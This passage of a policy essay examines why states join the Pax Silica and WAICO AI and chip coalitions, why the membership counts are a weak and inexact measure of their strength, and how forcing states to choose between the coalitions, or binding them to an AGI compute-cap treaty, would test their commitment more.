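The countries in between mostly talk about business. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions secure supply chains and new opportunities for European companies. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, an Emirati minister called the coalition a "practical framework" and spoke of investments and shared projects. A computing professor in Singapore told Fortune (2025) that the country gets to take part when Washington discusses joint ventures in chips, and gets some protection against shortages. These are sensible reasons to sign, but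 none involves restraint.

Some European analysts are less impressed. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration mainly as a signal to the rest of the world, because it adds no new semiconductor policy to the export controls, subsidies and mining deals that the United States already had. A government that shares this view can sign without committing to much and remain free to join other projects, including a middle-power project like the one in Abecassis and colleagues' "Blueprint".

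### What the counts leave out

WAICO had 38 signatories in August and Pax Silica had 25. This count is a weak measure of their strength, because Japan or the Netherlands alone can matter more to the chip supply than a dozen countries that make no part of a chip. The counts are also inexact. For June, The National gave 24 members of Pax Silica but named 21, while Bean counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Most of the world's states had joined neither coalition, even if the EU's signature covers all 27 of its members.

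The larger problem is that signing requires so little of a state. The earlier inequality, p × B − C > O, assumes that a state gives up its outside option O when it accepts an offer. A state that signs a non-binding declaration keeps O, so it signs whenever p × B is greater than C. Since C is close to zero, even a small chance of a small benefit is enough. A coalition could collect 100 signatures without changing any signatory's behavior.

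The draft letter would have changed this by making states choose. Suppose Pax Silica is worth 5 to one state and WAICO is worth 3. If the state can join both, it gets 8, and its signatures show only that each is worth something to it. If it has to choose, it keeps Pax Silica and gives up the 3 from WAICO, which is evidence that the American offer persuaded it. But a second state that values Pax Silica at 2 and WAICO at 3 would leave for the Chinese side. Forcing the choice makes membership more informative, but it also drives away the least committed states, which a project trying to prevent a race may most want to keep.

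Even a forced choice between these coalitions would test governments less than an AGI treaty would. A government that picked Pax Silica would lose some Chinese training courses and goodwill, while one that accepted a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP might lose a future industry and would have to let foreign inspectors count its chips. India and the United Arab Emirates have signed everything Washington has offered them since the start of 2026, but both want large AI industries of their own, and nobody has yet asked them to limit what they train.
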